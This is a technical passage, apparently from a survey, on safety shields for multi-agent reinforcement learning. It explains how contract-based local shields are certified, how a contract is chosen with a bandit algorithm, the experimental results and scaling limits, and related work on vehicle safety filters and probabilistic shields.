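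Some teams have no suitable order. If the line of cars drives around a circular track, the last car is directly ahead of the first, so every car has another behind it. Whichever car comes first in the order has to make its promise without assuming that the car behind will brake, and no shield can keep that promise. Adalat and colleagues, who reuse the line of cars as one of their test environments, remove the need for an order by checking all the promises together.

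Cascading learning has a similar restriction. On the circular track, each car's behaviour affects the car behind it, and the effect travels all the way round, so there would be no car to train first even if the shields prevented every collision.

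## Local shields built from promises certified together

When every agent depends on another, as on the circular track, the agents cannot make their promises one after another. Adalat and colleagues therefore write one promise for each agent, call the set a contract, and test all its promises in a single computation. If the contract passes, each agent may rely on the promises of all the others.

In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns most from (1, 0). If each agent may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, the team is limited to (0, 0). If agent 2 promises always to choose 0, agent 1 can safely choose either action, so the team can choose (1, 0). The promise still rules out (0, 1), which is safe but earns less.

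This example would also work with promises in a fixed order, because agent 2 can keep its promise without help. The new method also differs in using a program to search for the promises and in choosing the agents' contract based on the team's reward.

### From promises to permitted actions

Each promise is a safety formula in LTL. It may mention only certain propositions, which the designer assigns to that agent. The method tests a contract and turns it into local shields as follows:

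1. It checks that the promises together imply the team's safety specification.
2. It compiles each promise into an automaton that enters a bad state, and stays there, once the promise is broken beyond repair.
3. It combines the automata with the model of the environment. A state of this product is $x = (s, q_1, \dots, q_n)$, where $s$ is the environment state and $q_i$ is the state of agent $i$'s automaton.
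4. It starts with the set $W$ of all product states and removes those in which a promise is broken. It also removes every state that has no non-empty Cartesian set of joint actions

$$R = R^1 \times \dots \times R^n \quad \text{with} \quad \mathrm{Post}(x, a) \subseteq W \text{ for every } a \in R,$$

where $\mathrm{Post}(x, a)$ contains all the states that could follow. It repeats this until nothing more drops out. What remains is the Cartesian winning region.

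5. If the initial state is in this region, the contract is certified. For each state in the region, the method picks one suitable set $R$ and gives agent $i$ the list $R^i$.

The Cartesian condition does not make the region smaller. A single joint action is a Cartesian set, so step 4 keeps a state exactly when the team has at least one safe joint action there. Certifying a contract therefore amounts to solving a centralized safety game in which the promises are the rule. The team loses safe joint actions only in step 5, when the method must pick one Cartesian set.

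Adalat and colleagues pick the set with the largest total number of individual actions. They break ties by the number of joint actions, and then by a fixed order of the actions. This can lead to low reward, for example in level-based foraging, one of their test environments. Two agents must pick up a piece of food that is too heavy for one, and the safety rule forbids failed attempts. When both stand next to the food, they must either both load it or both do something else. With six actions each, the first option allows only one joint action and the second allows up to 25, so the method would pick the second and the agents would never collect the food. A stricter contract, in which both promise to load whenever they are ready, would leave only the joint action that earns the reward.

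### Why agents may rely on one another

Mutual reliance failed for the two robots holding up a beam because each robot's model left out the case in which both let go. The joint test covers every combination of the robots' listed actions. If both lists contained "hold" and "let go", the Cartesian set would include the case in which both let go and the beam falls, so the method would reject that set. It could still let one robot choose freely while the other holds on.

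The safety proof is then the same induction over time as for a centralized shield. Certification requires the product state to start in the winning region, and every combination of actions from the agents' lists keeps it there at the next step. All the promises therefore hold forever, and together they imply the safety specification.

On the circular track, each car could promise not to hit the car ahead, provided that nobody hits it from behind. Suppose no crash has happened up to time $t$ and the cars are in the winning region. Then every car is still undamaged and under control, and every permitted combination of moves avoids a crash at the next step too. By induction, no crash ever happens, so no car ever has to deal with one.

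This type of argument is much older than shielded learning. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which concerns computer networks, credits Misra and Chandy (1981) with using induction over time to justify circular promises. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) uses the same type of argument for a safety filter that replaces an unsafe action with a similar safe one. The filter checks that all vehicles could still brake to a stop without colliding. The safety margin between two vehicles may shrink by a limited amount in each step, and each vehicle keeps to its share of that amount.

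Xu and colleagues also tested a variant in which each vehicle kept clear only of the path that the other would take if it braked. In 4 of 60 simulation runs, the vehicles lost their safety guarantee, although they did not collide. Each vehicle had kept its promise, but the promises did not limit what happened when neither vehicle braked as expected. Step 1 of the contract method is meant to catch this kind of gap.

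### What each agent must work out for itself

An agent's list depends on the product state, which includes the whole environment state and the state of every agent's automaton. To act without messages, the agent has to work out its list from the name of the current contract and its own past observations, but it does not need to know the other agents' lists.

This is easy if every agent sees the full state, since each can then run all the automata itself. It may be impossible if agents see only part of the state, as the circle and the triangle do on the 3-by-3 grid. Adalat and colleagues require it for decentralized execution, but their certification algorithm does not test it, so a contract can pass and still be unusable without communication. Yang and Yoshida compute each agent's list from its observations alone, but the list is sometimes empty.

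In the experiments, the agents receive the name of the contract and enough extra information to determine their lists. A simulator can easily supply this information, but a robot would need sensors to get it. The warehouse robots in one test have a sensor range of only one cell.

### Whether the best policy survives

The contracts that pass certification form a library. Adalat and colleagues prove that the library preserves the team's best safe behaviour on one condition. Let $\pi^*$ be a deterministic policy that earns the most of all safe policies. If some contract $\mathcal{C}^*$ in the library permits everything $\pi^*$ does, then

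$$\max_{\mathcal{C} \text{ in library}} \; \max_{\pi \text{ permitted by } \mathcal{C}} J(\pi) = J(\pi^*),$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward of the team. The proof is short. Every policy that a certified contract permits is safe, so none can earn more than $\pi^*$, and $\mathcal{C}^*$ permits $\pi^*$ itself.

The hard part is meeting the theorem's condition, because the theorem does not show that the library contains a suitable contract or how to find one. In the two-agent example, the contract in which agent 2 always chooses 0 meets the condition, but a library containing only the contract in which agent 1 always chooses 0 would have no suitable contract.

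A rich enough language can always express a contract that permits only the actions of the best policy $\pi^*$, but the designer would already have to know $\pi^*$, and the agents would have nothing left to learn. *Compositional Synthesis of Modular Systems* uses the same extreme case to prove that its search for strategies and promises is complete. If strategies that jointly satisfy the rule exist, then so do suitable promises, because each promise can describe its strategy exactly, though the practical question is whether a short promise is enough.

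In the experiments, the promises had to be very short. The search limited formulas to a depth of two, which allows "always $p$" and "$p$ in the next step" but not a condition inside a condition. Each agent could have at most two such obligations. The designers had to build more complicated promises into the propositions. For example, they defined a proposition that is false whenever an empty warehouse robot keeps blocking one that carries a requested shelf. The program can then find the promise "always yield", but only because the designers have already defined yielding. Brorholt and colleagues left the task of finding promises to the designer, and part of that task remains.

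In these shields, a promise is either kept or broken. *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) proposes contracts that also describe how agents must coordinate to achieve the best value of a shared goal. These contracts are for design and verification, but Adalat and colleagues name quantitative promises as a next step for shields.

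### Choosing a contract during training

The agents do not know in advance which contract will earn the most. They find out with a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, record the average return $y$, and then choose the contract for the next block. At first they try every contract in the library once. After that, they choose the contract with the highest value of

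$$\hat\mu_{\mathcal{C}} + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log\big(1 + \max\{1, \sum_{\mathcal{C}'} N_{\mathcal{C}'}\}\big)}{N_{\mathcal{C}}}}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the contract's average score and $N_{\mathcal{C}}$ is the number of blocks in which the agents have used it. The second term is a bonus for contracts with little recent data, and $\beta$ sets its size. After each block, the algorithm multiplies all earlier counts and scores by 0.95 to give old results less weight. The agents keep learning, so a contract that did badly at the start may do well later.

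Suppose there are two contracts, A and B, and the agents try B once and then use A for 13 blocks. B's count has fallen to about 0.51 and A's is about 9.7. With $\beta = 1$, the bonus is 2.17 for B and 0.50 for A, so the agents return to B unless A's average score is at least 1.67 points higher. Whether this makes sense depends on the size of the rewards. In Connector, one of the test environments, an agent's return ranges only from about −0.4 to 1, so the agents would go back to B however badly it had done. Adalat and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 for level-based foraging, to stop the agents from returning to safe but unproductive contracts, but kept it at 1 everywhere else.

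Agents may change contracts only between episodes, and they must all change together. Suppose the two agents in the first example switch from a contract in which agent 2 always chooses 0 to one in which agent 1 always chooses 0. If agent 1 misses the message, both lists contain 1, and the agents can choose (1, 1) even though each obeys a certified shield, because the two shields come from different contracts. The agents must also wait for the episode to end because certification covers only the initial states, and a state in the middle of an episode may be outside the new contract's winning region.

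Training therefore requires the agents to communicate at the end of each block, when they agree on the next contract and, if their rewards differ, share their average returns. Longer blocks would make these messages rarer but slow down the choice of contract. After training, when the contract is fixed, the agents need no messages, provided each can work out its own list. Because every contract in the library is certified, a poor choice during training lowers reward but does not make the agents unsafe. There is no proof that the algorithm will settle on the best contract.

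### Two doors and a runner

In Pressure Plate, a runner must pass through two doors on a 7-by-4 grid to reach its goal. Each door is open only while another agent, its holder, stands on a matching plate. The runner earns reward for approaching the goal and 10 points for reaching it, while the holders earn reward for approaching their plates.

The safety rule is that the runner must never get trapped:

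$$\Phi = \Box \bigwedge_{k \in \{0,1\}} \big((\neg Z \land (I_k \lor A_k)) \rightarrow B_k\big).$$

$Z$ means that the runner has reached the goal. $I_k$ means that it is in door $k$, $A_k$ means that it is beyond that door, and $B_k$ means that it can still get back to the near side. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the runner needs no way back after that.

Suppose the runner enters door 0 in the same step that holder 0 leaves its plate. The door closes and may trap the runner. Either move alone would have been harmless, like the choice of 1 in the first example.

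The runner cannot hold either door open, so it can guarantee this rule by itself only if it stays out of both. Adalat and colleagues report that independent shields built directly from the rule, one for each agent, do not exist. For comparison, they therefore gave the runner a stricter rule, which forbids it to enter or pass any door, and left the holders unrestricted. This keeps the runner safe but also prevents it from reaching the goal.

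The certified contract is

$$\langle\, \Box H_0,\; \Box H_1,\; \Phi \,\rangle,$$

where $H_k$ means that holder $k$ has not abandoned its plate before the runner reaches the goal. The contract works like this:

1. Holder 0 walks to its plate and door 0 opens. From then on, its list contains only actions that keep it on the plate.
2. The runner's list now includes entering door 0, because the way back will stay open whatever holder 0 picks from its list.
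3. The same happens at door 1, and the runner reaches the goal.

The contract does not force the holders to walk to their plates, so the agents have to learn this from the reward. If the holders never go, the doors stay closed and the runner waits safely.

Pressure Plate does not need circular promises either. A holder can always stay on its plate, since the simulator cancels any move into an occupied cell, so the holders could make their promises first and the runner could rely on them, as in the method of Brorholt and colleagues. The warehouse is a better example of a use for circular promises, because a robot that blocks the queue and one that carries a shelf may have to make matching moves in the same step.

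### Results in six environments

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithm variants in six environments, with three seeds and one million steps per run. Eight variants had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two had contract shields. The ordinary shields had to guarantee safety whatever the other agents did, except in a variant that controlled the whole team centrally.

The table lists the contracts that the search considered and certified. The last column shows whether each agent could have an independent local shield for the chosen safety rule.

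| Environment | Learning agents | Safety rule | Considered | Certified | Independent shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 | every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 | yes |
| Connector | 2 | reserved routes stay clear | 4,097 | 81 | no |
| Flatland | 2 | no train ends up in a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | yes |
| Level-based foraging | 2 | no attempt to load food fails | 4,097 | 390 | yes |
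| Pressure Plate | 3 | the runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | no |
| RWARE (warehouse) | 2 | empty robots make way for loaded ones | 1,369 | 16 | no |

Where independent shields were available, agents with contract shields earned more reward than agents with independent ones. Their results approached those of the centrally controlled shielded variant, which can choose joint actions directly. But the rewards appear only as learning curves, and three runs per setting are too few for precise comparisons.

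The independent shields were also a weak baseline. In foraging, an agent cannot know whether its teammate will help, so a shield that is safe whatever the teammate does must forbid loading. Agents with such shields could never collect the food.

Tasks marked "no" in the last column may still have a decentralized shield of another kind. Every certified contract guarantees a safe joint action in every state of its winning region, so if the agents can see the state, one could also use the 2022 decomposition, which needs only a centralized shield to start from. The experiments include neither that method nor the ordered promises of Brorholt and colleagues, so it is unclear how much better contract shields are than other shields that let agents rely on one another.

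The agents also had less choice than the numbers of certified contracts suggest. In each environment, at most two contracts in the library were stricter than the safety rule itself, and in the warehouse none were. A contract that implies the rule without being stricter is equivalent to it. In Pressure Plate, the library held only one contract, so the bandit algorithm had no alternatives to select from. The warehouse result suggests that joint certification can help even without extra promises. Each robot only had to keep its own part of the original rule, but its shield no longer had to allow for a teammate that ignored the other part.

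Training with contract shields took no longer than with independent ones. With independent PPO, one of the learning methods, it took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours, depending on the environment. These times exclude building the library, which is the computationally demanding part of the method.

### The joint model comes back

Brorholt and colleagues could compute each local shield from a few variables, but contract certification uses a product that contains the full state of the environment. For ten agents on a 10-by-10 grid, the positions alone give $10^{20}$ states. If each agent makes one promise of the form "always $p$", whose automaton has two states, the product can be up to $2^{10}$ times larger, or about $10^{23}$ states. A coarser abstraction can reduce this number, but it must still keep everything relevant to any agent's promise.

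The method must also repeat the computation for each contract that passes the first check, and the number of possible contracts also grows exponentially with the number of agents. The warehouse has 1,369 contracts, or 37 × 37, which suggests that each of the two robots has 37 possible promises. Ten robots with the same options would have about $5 \times 10^{15}$ contracts. The search can stop early, as it did in most of the environments when it reached its limit, but then it may miss the contract that permits the best policy.

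The experiments do not test how far the method scales, since the default tasks have only two or three learning agents. The car platoon, for example, has three cars with speeds between 0 and 2, while the original study had ten cars with speeds between −10 and 20.

The filter of Xu and colleagues handles circular promises without a joint model, because its safety rule concerns only single vehicles and pairs, and every vehicle can always brake along its route as a fallback. Each vehicle solves a small problem that involves only its neighbours. The average computing time per step rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds as the number of vehicles rose from 2 to 50, whereas a centralized version took longer than the 100 milliseconds available once there were 20 vehicles. Unlike contract shields, the filter requires every vehicle to broadcast its state and route in each step.

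### A teammate that breaks its promise

The safety proof assumes that every agent always picks an action from its list. If agent 2 in the first example has no shield and chooses 1, agent 1 may choose 1 in the same step, because its own shield permits it. In Pressure Plate, a holder that walks away can trap the runner, and no action on the runner's list will reopen the door.

Even a harmless breach ends the guarantee. Suppose agent 2 chooses 1 while agent 1 chooses 0. The team is still safe, but agent 2's automaton is now permanently in a bad state, so the product state has left the winning region. The shields are defined only inside this region, so agent 1 no longer has a list. A real system would need a backup, such as switching to independent shields. Switching works only if such shields exist and the team is still in a state from which they can keep it safe.

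Independent filters work better when each assumes the worst possible actions from all other agents, as in *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025). If one agent's filter finds an acceptable action, the safety condition holds for the whole team, whatever the others do. In the first example, agent 1 could guarantee this by choosing 0. But such an action may not exist, even when a centralized filter would find a safe joint action.

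Xu and colleagues replaced all 1,264 drivers in recordings of a German roundabout with cooperating automated vehicles, which had no collisions and cut the median travel time by 14%. Most of the gain came from entering the roundabout through smaller gaps. The automated vehicles were likely to enter first if the next vehicle was at least 1.39 seconds away, while human drivers waited for a gap of 3.89 seconds. In one case, the vehicle already in the roundabout had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second. A cooperating vehicle will do that, but a human driver with right of way might not. The researchers leave traffic that includes human drivers to future work.

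*Enhancing System-Level Safety in Mixed-Autonomy Platoon via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Yan and Yang, 2024) studies platoons that mix automated and human-driven cars. It does not assume that human drivers will avoid hitting the car ahead, and it estimates their behaviour from data. In simulations, the method kept the automated cars safe and made the human-driven ones safer. This result is more modest than a guarantee for every car, but it does not depend on promises from the human drivers.

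Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested partly shielded teams directly. Their shields make risky actions less likely instead of forbidding them:

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{safe} \mid s)}\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

If an agent is equally likely to choose a safe action and one that is safe half the time, the shield lowers the probability of the risky action from a half to a third. This improves safety in expectation but does not guarantee a safe action at any single step. "Safe" here can also mean following a social norm such as cooperation.

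In one experiment, five agents each decided whether to pay into a common pot, which was then multiplied by a random factor and split equally among them. The number of agents with a shield that made them always pay in varied from zero to five. When the average factor was between 1 and 5, teams with more shielded agents cooperated more and earned more. When the average was 0.5, paying in lost money, so teams with more shielded agents earned less.

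Part of the rise in cooperation is automatic, because each additional shield adds an agent that always pays in. The unshielded agents have a reason to keep their coins and still take a share of the payout. If each of five agents has one coin, the factor is 2.5 and only the two shielded agents pay in, those two end up with 1 coin each and the other three with 2 each. If all five paid in, each would end up with 2.5.

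Unshielded agents became more cooperative when they shared their neural networks with shielded ones. In a second experiment, five agents could hunt stags together or gather plants alone. When only two of the five were shielded, the team cooperated much more if all five agents shared both their policy network and the network that estimates future rewards. The shield affected the training of the shared networks, so the unshielded agents learned the same habits. A designer who trains the whole team can use this effect, but it offers no protection against a human driver or another company's robot, because neither shares a network with the team.
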